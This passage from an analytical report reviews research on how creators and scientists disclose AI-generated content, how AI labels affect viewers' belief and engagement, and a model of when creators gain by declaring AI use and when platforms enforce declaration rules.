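Computer scientists are the main exception. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found AI statements in 40% of the papers accepted by one major conference in 2025 and 64% of those submitted to another for 2026. Some authors stated that they had not used AI, so these are not rates of admitted use, and there is no estimate of actual use to compare them with. But they show that self-declaration can become normal in a community where AI use carries little stigma and conferences ask about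 it.

But the computer scientists most often declared using AI to polish text and edit code. The 109 researchers surveyed by Mohapatra and Pruthi considered these uses much less important to disclose than generating data or proposing hypotheses. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) describes a similar imbalance in a small sample of declarations from other papers. About 80% mentioned proofreading or editing, and only 3.5% mentioned generating text.

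Some people choose not to disclose their AI use. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* cites a *Nature* survey of 5,000 researchers. Among mid-career researchers, 17% said they had used AI to write part of a paper without disclosing it, and another 47% said they hadn't but would be willing to.

Hiding a chatbot's help with an abstract does not mislead readers the way a fake war video misleads viewers, so scientists' and creators' disclosure rates are not directly comparable. But scientists publish under their own names and have careers to lose, while many creators are anonymous. If even scientists mostly declare the uses that nobody minds, it is not surprising that creators do too.

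### The fakes that nobody spots

Most of the social media rates depend on people recognising AI content by eye, and people miss the most convincing fakes. Rijsbosch and colleagues counted a post as AI-generated only if they saw clear signs, and they set aside 14 posts as unclear. Five posts that they could not identify as AI had an AI label. Unless those labels were wrong, the annotators had missed AI-generated posts even after studying them at length.

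They knew about those five only because of the labels. They would have recorded an equally convincing fake without a label as a genuine post and not noticed the mistake.

The true labelling rate may therefore be lower than the measured rate. If the posts on risky topics included another 20 deepfakes that the annotators missed, and two of these had labels, the rate would fall from 14 in 43 (33%) to 16 in 63 (25%). The true rate could also be higher, because some of the best commercial generators attach provenance signals that trigger an automatic label. But someone who works hard to make a convincing fake and wants people to believe it is unlikely to declare it.

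The 2025 search audit has the same weakness. Its annotators identified a quarter of the TikTok results as AI and were unsure about another 3.7%. If all the uncertain videos were undisclosed AI, the disclosure rate would drop from about 42% to 37%. This adjustment doesn't account for AI videos that the annotators mistook for real ones.

This problem affects the study of mass-producing accounts less, because a page full of near-identical clips reveals that an account uses AI even when a single clip would not. The study's 42% is therefore the most reliable of these declaration rates, but it leaves out anyone who posts an occasional fake among genuine clips.

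## What do viewers conclude from an AI label or its absence?

An AI label makes viewers slightly less likely to believe a post, often even when the post is true. It may also make them trust the unlabelled posts around it slightly more, because they take a post without a label to be genuine when other posts carry one. Researchers call this second effect implied authenticity. Ershov and Mitchell's model predicts something similar for hidden ads.

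Creators and platforms label only some AI content, so labelling could backfire if it made viewers trust unlabelled fakes much more. In the experiment that best allows a comparison, the extra trust was about a fifth as large as the doubt that labels caused.

### What a label does to the labelled post

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 24 mock social media posts to 1,354 people from the US and the EU. Half of the posts made true claims and half made false ones. In each half, AI had generated half of the pictures. One group saw no labels, another saw "AI-Generated" on every AI picture, and the last group saw posts of which a third were wrongly labelled or wrongly left unlabelled.

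When a false claim came with an AI picture, labeling the picture as AI raised how often participants rejected the claim from about 82% to 85%.

Participants who saw labels were also less likely to believe true claims with AI pictures, such as the claim that Lady Gaga would appear in the second season of *Wednesday*. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, though the difference was barely significant. Höltervennhoff and colleagues conclude that people used the label as a shortcut for judging the claim, even though it only described the picture.

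*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found much the same with news headlines, in two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and the UK. In the first, an AI label lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 2.7 percentage points, whether the headline was true or false and whether a person or ChatGPT had written it. Labelling false headlines as false lowered the ratings by 9.3 points, so readers evidently didn't take "AI-generated" to mean "false".

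*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments, with 11,044 people in total, in which labels on AI images reduced belief in true political posts. But *It Works When It Works* (Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong, 2025) found that labels changed people's views about where a political image came from, not about whether it was true. The Debrief reports that in an experiment with more than 400 people, AI labels made science misinformation more credible and accurate science posts less credible. The increase in misinformation's credibility is unusual enough to need repeating before anyone bases a policy on it.

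Labels may matter less for arguments than for pictures. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policy. An AI label made no significant difference to how persuasive the messages were. This is reasonable because an argument for paying college athletes can be sound whoever wrote it, while an AI-generated picture of an explosion is poor evidence that the explosion happened.

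### Fakes that work even when people know

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested whether people disregard a video once they know it is fake. The first two of its three experiments, with 175 and 275 Americans, used a video in which a fictional local official seemed to admit to taking a bribe. Some participants first read a warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake".

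In the second experiment, 86% of those who saw the deepfake without a warning judged the official guilty because of the video, compared with 47% of those who got the specific warning. In a control group, where background noise covered the confession, 10% did. The warning therefore removed about half of the video's influence.

The third experiment, with 223 people in the UK, used an AI-generated video of a vegan influencer confessing that she had eaten meat. The warning reduced the share who believed her confession from 88% to 56%.

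About half of the participants who received the warning and agreed that the video was fake still relied on what the video showed (28 of 52 in the first experiment and 15 of 30 in the third). Others may have relied on it because they doubted the warning.

The fictional set-up may have encouraged this. Someone watching a film can call a character guilty while knowing that an actor is playing him, and some participants may have answered in the same way. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. The groups were also small. Only 34 people saw the deepfake after the specific warning in the second experiment.

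But participants read the warning before the video started, so it was much harder to miss than a platform's label. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either an agency photo or a matching AI image. The picture appeared with or without a credit or label. Afterwards, participants did not remember well where it had come from.

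False warnings also affect people's judgments. When Clark and Lewandowsky told participants that the genuine video of the official was a deepfake, the share who judged him guilty based on the video fell from 90% to 66%. They suggest avoiding general reminders that deepfakes exist, because such a reminder made participants less sure of the official's guilt without making them more likely to identify the deepfake.

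### Labels about origin and labels about harm

A label can describe how a picture was made ("AI-generated") or how it might affect viewers ("misleading"). In 2023, Epstein and others studied how people in the United States, Mexico and Brazil understand such terms. According to a summary by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, participants correctly associated "AI generated" with AI content but took "deepfake" and "manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them.

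Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, distinguish process labels, such as "AI-generated", from harm labels, such as "manipulated". In late 2023 they showed each of 7,579 Americans one post containing a misleading AI image that had circulated online. In their first experiment, the "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary), which would move someone with average belief down to about the 44th percentile. The "manipulated" label lowered it by 0.27, which would move the same person to about the 39th.

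In the second experiment, a label stating both that AI had generated the image and that it could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations. Such labels seem the best choice for misinformation, but self-declaration can realistically supply only process labels, which state that AI was used. A platform has to check a post's claim before calling it misleading, and a creator who wants to deceive people is unlikely to describe their own post that way.

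The difference between the two may also be smaller than the American results suggest. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect*, ran an experiment with 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Participants' belief that the pictured event had happened fell by 0.27 standard deviations with an "AI-generated" label and by 0.28 with a "Misleading" label. However, the text under "Misleading" also said that AI had generated the media, so the experiment shows only that adding a warning to this information made almost no difference.

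A label's design affects how much people trust the label. Gamage and others compared ten designs that varied in tone, colour and icons, position, and amount of detail. According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, every design led participants to believe that AI had generated or edited the content, but participants trusted some designs more than others. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), participants found more detailed labels clearer, more informative and more trustworthy.

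None of this helps people who overlook the label. Some of Wittenberg and colleagues' participants said they had not noticed it at first, even though they were looking at a single post.

### What a missing label should mean

Suppose a feed contains 100 posts. AI made 20 of them, and 10 of those have a label. No genuine post is labelled. A viewer sees an unlabelled post and cannot tell from the content whether it is genuine.

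If the feed had no labels at all, she should put the chance that AI made the post at 20%. With labels, 90 posts remain unlabelled and AI made 10 of them, so the chance falls to 10/90, or about 11%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

P(AI | no label) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.11

The viewer is therefore right to trust an unlabelled post more than she would in a feed without labels, but she can trust it too much. If she believes that the platform labels all AI content, she puts the chance that the post is AI-generated at zero, which is 11 percentage points too low.

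The table shows how this error changes with the share of AI posts that have a label. The fourth column gives the true chance that AI made an unlabelled post, which is also the error of a viewer who assumes that every AI post has a label.

| AI posts labelled | AI posts without a label | All posts without a label | Chance that an unlabelled post is AI-made | Average error if trust in labels grows with labelling |
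|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 98 | 18.4% | 1.8 points |
| 25% | 15 | 95 | 15.8% | 3.9 points |
| 50% | 10 | 90 | 11.1% | 5.6 points |
| 75% | 5 | 85 | 5.9% | 4.4 points |
| 90% | 2 | 82 | 2.4% | 2.2 points |

As labelling improves, the error made by a viewer who fully trusts the labels falls from 18 points to 2. But few people would trust a system that labels one AI post in ten, because they would keep seeing obvious fakes without labels. The last column assumes that the share of viewers who think labelling is complete equals the share of AI posts that have labels, and that everyone else judges correctly. Under these assumptions, the average error is largest when about half of AI posts are labelled.

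That assumption is arbitrary, but the pattern is plausible. Missing labels mislead few people when hardly anyone relies on labels, or when nearly all fakes have them. Most of the audits of AI labelling found labels or disclosures on between a third and three-fifths of AI posts, which is worryingly close to the middle of the range, where missing labels could mislead more people.

An average also hides differences between kinds of post. Suppose the feed has 50 news posts and 50 entertainment posts, with 10 AI posts in each group, and creators label 9 of the AI entertainment posts but only 1 of the AI news posts. Half of all AI posts still have a label, but AI made 9 of the 49 unlabelled news posts (18%) and only 1 of the 41 unlabelled entertainment posts (2%). A viewer who learns that unlabelled entertainment is rarely made by AI, and assumes the same about news, will greatly underestimate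 how many unlabelled news posts AI made.

### What viewers do conclude

Real viewers seem to infer much less from a missing label than the fully trusting viewer would. Pawelczyk and colleagues showed each participant 12 Instagram-style posts, six with real photographs and six with AI-generated or AI-altered images. In the two groups that saw labels, three of the six AI images were labelled. Participants rated whether each event had really happened, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. A label lowered the rating of an AI image by about 0.09, while seeing labels on other images raised the rating of unlabelled images by 0.019.

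The ratings rose by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. A viewer who knew how the experiment worked but couldn't tell the images apart would have raised them by 17. Six of the 12 images were real, and all six were among the nine unlabelled ones, so an unlabelled image had a 67% chance of being real, up from 50% for the full set. Participants didn't know how many fakes had labels and could partly judge the images by eye, so they had no reason to move the full 17 points. But the average participant clearly didn't treat a missing label as proof that an image was real.

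The extra trust also seems to have gone mainly to real photographs. The effect was 0.024 for real photographs and 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, and only the first was statistically significant. The experiment was too small to establish that the two effects differ.

Taken at face value, these results mean that labelling reduces overall belief in AI images once it covers about 17% of them, because each label lowers belief in one AI image by 0.091, while belief in each unlabelled AI image rises by 0.019. At the 33% coverage that Rijsbosch and colleagues measured for deepfakes on risky topics, the average fall would be just under 0.02. This calculation assumes that the rise in belief for unlabelled images stays the same however many posts have labels, and that all fakes do equal harm. If the unlabelled fakes are the most harmful, labelling could still do more harm than good.

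Other evidence supports implied authenticity. In *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that people who saw AI labels were more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made pictures, such as a claim that someone had seen an unknown species in Chernobyl. Even perfect AI labelling would not prevent this mistake, because viewers can correctly conclude that AI didn't make a picture and still wrongly believe its caption.

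Altay and Gilardi found no significant effect on unlabelled headlines in either experiment, although one group in the first saw labels on only half of the AI headlines. In the second, everyone, including the group that saw no labels, had read that any AI headlines would be labelled, so this comparison group already had reason to think its headlines were human-written. That weakens the null result, as does the imprecision of the estimate, which ranges from about −0.01 to 0.02 when converted to a scale from 0 to 1 and just includes the German result. Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong found only "limited evidence" of implied authenticity for political images.

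Many viewers may already assume that labelling is incomplete. Höltervennhoff and colleagues correctly labelled every AI picture they showed to one group, yet 67% of that group said they had noticed AI pictures without a label. The question may have prompted some of these answers, but people who expect some AI pictures to be unlabelled are unlikely to take a missing label as a guarantee that a picture is not AI-generated.

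Platforms could tell viewers that some AI posts have no label, but this may not be enough. Fact-check warnings have a similar side effect, making headlines without one seem more credible. That effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants, according to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026). Labelling genuine content may work better. According to Pawelczyk and colleagues, Pennycook and others found that "Verified" labels on some headlines removed the extra trust in unlabelled ones.

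### When AI made only part of a post

People tend to assume "AI-generated" means that AI did everything. In their second experiment, Altay and Gilardi gave some participants a definition of the label. When participants read that AI had only polished a journalist's article, or had written a first draft from a journalist's sources, the label had no significant effect on their ratings. When they read that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, the label lowered their ratings about as much as it did for participants given no definition.

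The same assumption could hurt the skincare influencer whose real video contains one AI-generated close-up. Viewers who see "AI-generated" may conclude that AI also invented her, or her opinion of the serum. The finance creator interviewed by LeeYouk expected viewers to scroll past a labelled post because they would think all of it was AI-made. Another interviewee described a backlash against an artist who had used AI only to adjust the colours of an animation.

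A small edit can also matter more than a fully generated scene. Pawelczyk and colleagues' experiment included a real photograph of Greta Thunberg in which someone had replaced the words on her sign. "AI-generated" would wrongly suggest that the whole scene was invented, while a label such as "edited with AI" could make the change sound trivial. The researchers thought "misleading" might suit the image better.

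People disagree about which AI edits need a label. In focus groups that Höltervennhoff and colleagues held with 18 people, a few participants thought minor edits needed no label, because people have used ordinary filters for years without one. Others wanted a label for every AI edit, since even a subtle change can alter what an image means. Some suggested separate wording for edited images, though one participant worried this would overcomplicate the system.

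Meta replaced its "Made with AI" label with "AI info" after users complained that the company had wrongly flagged their pictures. The new wording no longer implies that AI made the whole image, but it doesn't specify what AI did. The main experiments on belief used more explicit labels, so they don't show how people interpret "AI info" on a retouched photograph.

The closest evidence comes from Wittenberg and colleagues, who also tested a label describing an image as "edited or digitally altered". Participants found it less helpful than "AI-generated" for understanding how the image was made, but it reduced the image's credibility about as much. All of those images were misleading, so the doubt was justified. If viewers react the same way to harmless edits, vague wording will not protect honest creators from suspicion.

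LeeYouk tested a more precise alternative, in which creators mark the altered parts of an image and explain why they used AI. The 15 viewers who tried it reported becoming more aware of partial edits. They did not consistently trust the images more, even when they approved of the disclosure.

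## When does it pay a creator to declare?

A label may reduce a creator's likes, reach and income, while leaving it off does the creator no harm unless somebody finds out. Whether a creator gains by declaring therefore depends on the label discount (the fall in a post's engagement or perceived value that a label causes), the detection probability (the chance that somebody discovers an undeclared post), and what happens to the creator after discovery.

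Ad labels seem to hurt influencers little on average, although studies disagree. An AI label reduces a TikTok post's engagement by about 7%. Even a drop that small can make it worthwhile to hide AI use if platforms hardly ever catch anyone.

### What an ad label costs

Ads usually get less engagement than ordinary posts, but that gap doesn't measure how much engagement the label loses. An influencer who has already taken the brand's money is choosing between a labelled ad and an unlabelled one, and her followers may engage less with both than with her ordinary posts.

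Bertaglia and colleagues made roughly this comparison on Instagram. Labelled ads received 56,300 engagements on average, compared with 52,000 for the unlabelled posts that the researchers' classifier identified as ads. Ordinary posts did better than ads in every country except Brazil. The researchers conclude that followers react to the advertising rather than to the disclosure.

The 8% advantage for labelled ads doesn't mean that "#ad" attracts likes. Labelled ads did better than unlabelled ones in Brazil, worse in Germany and the United States, and almost the same in the Netherlands. A few celebrities also have a large effect on the averages. In March 2018, nine sponsored posts by the Brazilian singer Anitta accounted for 12.7% of the total engagement.

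Differences in who uses labels could easily hide a drop in likes caused by the labels. In this dataset, posts by influencers with more than 500,000 followers averaged 104,200 likes, and posts by smaller influencers averaged 5,700. Suppose a label reduces everyone's likes by 10%, and the large influencers publish 55% of the labelled ads but only 45% of the unlabelled ones. Labelled ads would then average about 53,900 likes and unlabelled ads about 50,000, even though every influencer gets fewer likes by adding a label.

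A larger comparison by HypeAuditor, an analytics company, and the Influencer Marketing Trade Body has the same problem. Stronach (2026), in *Study*, reports that they examined 583,000 sponsored Instagram posts from 116,000 creators and found that posts with "#ad" got more likes and comments. These averages don't show how the same influencer's ad would perform without the label. The trade body also has an interest in persuading influencers that disclosure is harmless.

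The best summary of the research is *Influencer marketing effectiveness* (Pan, Blut and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. For disclosure and engagement, it combined 23 samples with 8,082 people in total. The average correlation was 0.01, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.05 to 0.06. Disclosure's correlations with people's attitudes (−0.01) and their intention to buy (0.06) were not statistically significant either.

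The results behind these averages differ widely. For engagement, about 78% of the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. The meta-analysis also found no usable studies of how disclosure affects actual purchases, which matter most to an influencer who earns commission.

### Why studies of ad labels disagree

Some well-designed studies do find lower engagement with disclosed ads. Karagür, Becker and colleagues (2021), in *How, Why, and When Disclosure Type Matters for Influencer Marketing*, found this in a field study of Instagram posts, then ran three online experiments to find out why. Disclosure made people more likely to see the post as advertising, which lowered their trust in the influencer and their willingness to engage. But people also appreciated the influencer's openness, which raised both. Instagram's "Paid partnership" tag had the strongest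 effect on whether people saw the post as advertising.

A label can therefore help or hurt the creator, depending on which reaction is stronger. If viewers already know that a post is an ad, the label reveals little and may make the creator seem more honest. But viewers who took the post for a personal recommendation won't welcome learning that it is an ad. Cao and Belo, whose work Ershov and colleagues cite, found that disclosure increased engagement for some influencers.

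Whether a label is a creator's first may also matter. Qiang, Wang and Zhao (2020), in *This Post is Sponsored*, followed influencers on a large Chinese platform and compared those who disclosed a sponsorship with similar influencers who had not. Engagement fell significantly after an influencer's first disclosure. Followers learn from that first label that she takes money from brands, which may change how they see her later posts too. They probably learn much less from her later labels.

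Whether disclosure appears to help or hurt a creator can also depend on what a study measures. Qiang and colleagues found that likes fell more than comments and shares. In research on virtual influencers summarised by the ARF, an advertising research organisation, disclosing sponsorship made comments more positive but reduced engagement.

Small influencers probably have more to lose from disclosure than the averages suggest. Bertaglia and colleagues found that small influencers rarely get above-average engagement on sponsored posts, and think a change in the disclosure rules would hurt them more than it would hurt celebrities. Even if the average effect of disclosure is near zero, it could seriously hurt influencers whose ads succeed because they don't look like ads, and these influencers also have the strongest reason to leave the label off.

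### What an AI label costs

The evidence that declaring hurts creators is stronger for AI labels. *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) compared responses to TikTok posts before and after the platform required creators to declare AI-generated content. Posts with a declaration got 7% to 8% fewer likes and about 7% less combined engagement. Science Says' newsletter summary, *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement*, reports that the data covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts. The research later appeared in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, according to Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?*.

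Creators may have changed what they posted when they began using the label, so a comparison of real posts cannot fully separate the label's effect from that of the content. But the researchers also ran eight experiments, with plans registered in advance, and again found lower engagement.

Carney and colleagues attribute the fall in engagement to a weaker parasocial connection, the one-sided emotional bond viewers form with a creator, rather than to doubts about quality or a general dislike of AI. According to Science Says, people thought creators who used AI had put in 15.6% less effort, and felt 14.5% less connected to them. The fall disappeared when the AI tool seemed to require effort, as with Photoshop's Neural Filters.

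Rijsbosch and colleagues warn that lower engagement could discourage creators from declaring, and they cite similar findings on engagement by Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer (2026). Sørensen, writing for Copenhagen Business School, reports that people in that research engaged less with posts labelled as AI-generated or AI-enhanced than with human-made ones. The drop was largest for emotional content and smaller when AI had only enhanced the post.

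Declaring AI use can also damage trust in the person who declares it. LeeYouk cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory.

Other studies have found no fall in engagement. A 2025 audit of search results by Stanusch and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI content on TikTok. Labelled videos did not appear noticeably lower in the search results either. But engagement on TikTok varies enormously between videos, so the audit's sample could easily be too small to detect a 7% difference. Most of the videos also came from accounts that specialise in AI content, whose viewers have less of a bond with a human creator to lose.

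A few studies suggest a benefit. Lau's *This Video Was Made by AI* describes research in which disclosure increased engagement with short videos but lowered viewers' opinion of their quality. *The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* (Wang, Jung and Bapna, 2025) reports a field experiment in which disclosing that a virtual influencer was artificial generally provoked negative feelings. But among people who had interacted with virtual influencers before, highly realistic ones with a disclosure got more engagement than less humanlike ones. The label discount may therefore shrink as audiences get used to AI.

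For now, 7% is a reasonable estimate for an ordinary creator, but it is far too low for a fake war video, which may lose nearly all its appeal once viewers know AI made it.

### When hiding pays more than declaring

Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, model a creator's choice on a platform that requires AI declarations. She can make a post by hand, use AI and declare it, or use AI and hide it. The choice between declaring and hiding depends on five quantities:

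- *v* is the value of the AI content when it carries no label. A handmade post has a value of 1.
- *f* is the share of that value the post keeps when it has an AI label. If *f* is 0.9, the label discount is 10%.
- *k* captures the further loss of trust when the platform catches a creator hiding AI. If *k* is 0.8, the labelled post loses another 20% of its remaining value.
- *β* is the detection probability.
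- *p* is the penalty for hiding AI, such as lost income or reach, in the same units as *v*.

If she declares, the post is worth *fv*. If she hides the AI and gets away with it, the post is worth the full *v*. If the platform catches her, the post is worth *fkv* and she also pays the penalty. Production costs and the platform's percentage commission are the same whether she declares or hides, so they drop out of the comparison. She declares when:

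*fv* ≥ (1 − *β*)*v* + *β*(*fkv* − *p*)

Moving the penalty to one side gives:

*βp* ≥ (1 − *β*)*v* + *βfkv* − *fv*

Dividing by *β* gives the smallest penalty that makes declaring worthwhile:

*p* ≥ *v*[(1 − *β*) − *f*(1 − *βk*)] / *β*

Suppose AI content is as valuable as handmade content (*v* = 1), a label halves its value (*f* = 0.5), *k* is 0.8, and the platform catches 30% of hidden AI posts. Declaring earns 0.5. Hiding earns 1 if the post isn't caught and 0.4 if it is, an average of 0.82 before any penalty. The creator therefore gains 0.32 by hiding. To cancel that gain, a penalty imposed only 30% of the time has to be 0.32 / 0.3, or about 1.07, which is slightly more than the value of a handmade post.

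The table shows the smallest sufficient penalty for other values of *f* and *β*, with *v* = 1 and *k* = 0.8. A zero means that declaring is worthwhile even without a penalty.

| Share of value kept with a label (*f*) | 60% caught (*β* = 0.6) | 30% caught (*β* = 0.3) | 10% caught (*β* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 1.07 | 4.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 2.56 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| 0.93 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |

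Wu and colleagues assume that *β* is above one half because their model uses it for both the chance that the detector catches a hidden AI post and the chance that it correctly recognises a handmade one. A detector with a *β* of 0.1 would therefore flag 90% of handmade posts as AI, which no platform would tolerate. In practice, though, a cautious detector can miss most AI posts and still flag few handmade ones. A creator's choice between declaring and hiding depends only on the chance of catching hidden AI, so the formula still works when that chance is low.

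The penalties in the table make declaring better than hiding, but a creator may respond by giving up AI instead. Suppose the platform takes 30% of revenue, a handmade post costs 0.5 to produce, and AI halves that cost. With a 50% label discount, the creator earns 0.20 after costs by working by hand and only 0.10 by declaring AI. If the detection probability is 30%, a penalty of about 0.59 is enough to make working by hand better for her than hiding AI.

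### A smaller discount can replace much of the penalty

The formula is easier to interpret in another form:

*p* ≥ *v*[(1 − *f*) / *β* − (1 − *fk*)]

The first part is the label discount divided by the detection probability. The second is the value a post loses when the platform catches its creator, a loss that deters her even without a formal penalty. When detection is rare, the first part is much larger than the second, so halving the discount cuts the necessary penalty by at least half.

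If platforms catch 10% of hidden AI posts, reducing the label discount from 50% to 10% lowers the necessary penalty from 4.40 to 0.72. To get the same reduction through detection alone, platforms would have to catch about 38% of hidden posts. Changing a label's wording may be easier than nearly quadrupling the detection rate.

Carney and colleagues' findings suggest that a label could reduce the discount by explaining what the creator did herself, if viewers mark a post down because they think she made little effort. Science Says suggests an explanation such as "I spent 20 minutes on this visual". Viewers would probably mark the skincare influencer's video down less if the label said that AI made only the close-up of the cheek than if it seemed to cover the whole video. More detail may not be enough, though. In the 105-person experiment in *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content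 Stakes on User Perceptions*, more detailed labels did not change engagement.

If creators can describe their own AI use in flattering terms, some will exaggerate their effort, which a platform would find harder to check than whether they used AI. The aim should be to keep viewers from marking a post down because of a misunderstanding. They are right to mark it down if it shows fake results for a beauty product.

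With the 7% discount measured on TikTok, declaring is worthwhile without any penalty once the detection probability reaches about 27%, still assuming that viewers take off another 20% when the platform catches someone. Stanusch and colleagues' 2025 figures for mass-producing accounts imply a detection rate of about 2%. At that rate, even with this modest discount, declaring would be worthwhile only if the penalty were at least about 3.2 times the value of a post.

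The extra loss of trust also depends on viewers knowing that the creator hid something. On YouTube, viewers cannot see whether she or the platform applied the label, so they have no particular reason to trust her less when the platform did it. In that case *k* is 1 and the rule becomes:

*p* ≥ *v*(1 − *f*)(1 − *β*) / *β*

Without a penalty, a creator is better off hiding her use of AI whenever a label would hurt her at all and detection is less than certain, because the worst that can happen is that she gets the label she would have had by declaring. A platform could deter some creators from hiding AI use with little effort by showing viewers that it added the label after the creator failed to declare. But that would be unfair to a creator who expected the platform to recognise the file, or who misunderstood the rule.

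### Why a platform might stop enforcing the rule

Wu and colleagues find that a profit-seeking platform eventually loses its incentive to enforce its own rules. In their model, the platform takes a percentage of what posts earn. It does not keep the penalties, and it gains nothing when creators save time by using AI. It therefore chooses the penalty that produces the most valuable mix of posts.

In the earlier example, the creator's posts lose half their value when labeled, and the platform catches 60% of hidden AI. A handmade post is worth 1. If AI content is just as good, a hidden AI post is worth 0.64 on average, because viewers usually find out. The platform wants a penalty that makes this creator return to working by hand.

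Now suppose AI content is twice as valuable as handmade content. A hidden AI post is worth 1.28 on average, while a declared AI post or a handmade post is worth only 1. A penalty that stops her from hiding AI would reduce the platform's income from her by about a fifth.

Wu and colleagues assume that creators' label discounts are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and the platform has to set one penalty for all of them. When AI is only moderately valuable, the platform sets the penalty just high enough to prevent all hiding. As AI becomes more valuable, hiding becomes more tempting and the penalty has to rise. Beyond a certain point, the platform would lose too much valuable content by preventing all hiding, so it keeps the penalty constant and tolerates some. If AI becomes more valuable still, the platform eventually removes the penalty.

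With the earlier costs and commission, a detection probability of 60% and *k* at 0.8, nobody hides AI by their formulas until the value of AI content reaches about 0.84, so the platform needs no penalty below that value. The platform's preferred penalty then rises to 0.31 at a value of 1.3, stays there until about 1.9, and drops to zero. If the platform could drop the declaration rule entirely, it would do so sooner, at a value of about 1.4, and rely on its detector to label what it could.

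Once AI content is valuable enough for some creators to hide it, any improvement in detection reduces the platform's profit in the model, because it puts costly labels on more posts. The model treats detection as free, but a real platform would also have to pay for the detector.

Viewers' and creators' interests differ from the platform's. Requiring declarations always reduces the number of unlabeled AI posts that reach viewers, but it also always reduces creators' total profit. When AI content is better than handmade content, the requirement can also lower the average quality of what viewers see, because some creators avoid AI rather than accept the label.

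Platforms have not followed this path so far. YouTube began labelling some undeclared AI content in 2026, and TikTok appears to be detecting more of it than in 2025, while AI tools were improving quickly. One explanation is that AI content is still not valuable enough for platforms to prefer weak enforcement. Another is that platforms also worry about regulators, advertisers and viewers who might leave a feed full of fakes, none of which are in the model. The result is best read as a warning about what platforms would do if they cared only about commission.

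### What the model leaves out

Wu and colleagues assume that creators of handmade posts can always get a false AI flag removed without spending time or money. This is a generous assumption, because with a *β* of 0.6 the detector initially flags 40% of handmade posts as AI. In practice, appeals take time and some fail.

Suppose a platform sets a penalty of 4.4 to deter creators with a 50% label discount, wrongly flags 1% of handmade posts, and rejects half of the appeals. An honest creator with a 7% label discount would lose about 2.3% of her income on average. If the platform wrongly flagged 3%, she would lose about 7%, as much as an AI label would cost her. She might then label her handmade posts as AI to be safe, much as some German influencers seem to have put ad labels on unpaid posts. A heavy penalty therefore requires a very low rate of false positives or a dependable appeals process.

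The model also assumes that viewers trust unlabelled AI posts completely, although many people already suspect that some are fake. If suspicion takes 5% off the value of every unlabelled post, a creator with a 7% label discount has almost nothing to gain from hiding. At a detection probability of 10%, hiding would earn her 0.929 and declaring 0.930, even with no penalty.

This protection could disappear as labelling improves and people come to trust unlabelled posts more. Wu and colleagues' model leaves out this growing trust, which Ershov and Mitchell included in theirs. A penalty that works when few people trust unlabelled posts may need to rise once most people do.

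Income doesn't always follow engagement, either. If the skincare brand pays its influencer a flat fee, she earns the same from this deal even if she loses 7% of her likes, though the drop may weaken her position when she negotiates the next one. If she is caught not disclosing, she could lose several future deals. For an established influencer, that loss may be much larger than any penalty the platform imposes on one post.

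The opposite is true for someone who runs dozens of disposable accounts. A penalty of 4.4 is only the income from four or five average handmade posts, so a platform could impose it by briefly withholding an account's earnings. But a new account that has earned nothing has nothing to withhold, and its owner can open another. The formula gives the size of a sufficient penalty but doesn't account for whether the platform can collect it.

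Some creators also dislike deceiving their followers, and this can be enough to make them declare when the financial gain from hiding is small. With a 7% label discount and a 10% detection probability, hiding is worth only about 4% of a post's value. A creator who would give up that much to stay honest would declare even without a penalty.

Other creators don't carefully weigh whether to declare. Some declare AI in some posts and forget in others, as many of the mass-producing TikTok accounts may have done. For these creators, a reminder on the upload form would increase disclosure more than a larger penalty would.

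Someone who posts a fake to influence an election or frighten people may not want money, and a label would defeat most of the post's purpose. If *f* is zero and the detection probability is 10%, the penalty would have to be nine times what the deception is worth to them for declaring to pay. Losing advertising income is unlikely to matter that much to a propagandist. Removing the post quickly would be a stronger deterrent, because it reduces what the creator gains by leaving the label off.

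## Does the evidence on ads carry over to AI labels?

The record of ad disclosure is a good guide to which AI posts creators will declare, but not to how many. Anyone who knew that record in early 2025 could have predicted that creators would leave most AI posts undeclared, and that they would be least likely to declare posts when a label would hurt them most. The exact rate would have been much harder to predict, because published disclosure rates for ads range from 4% to 84%.

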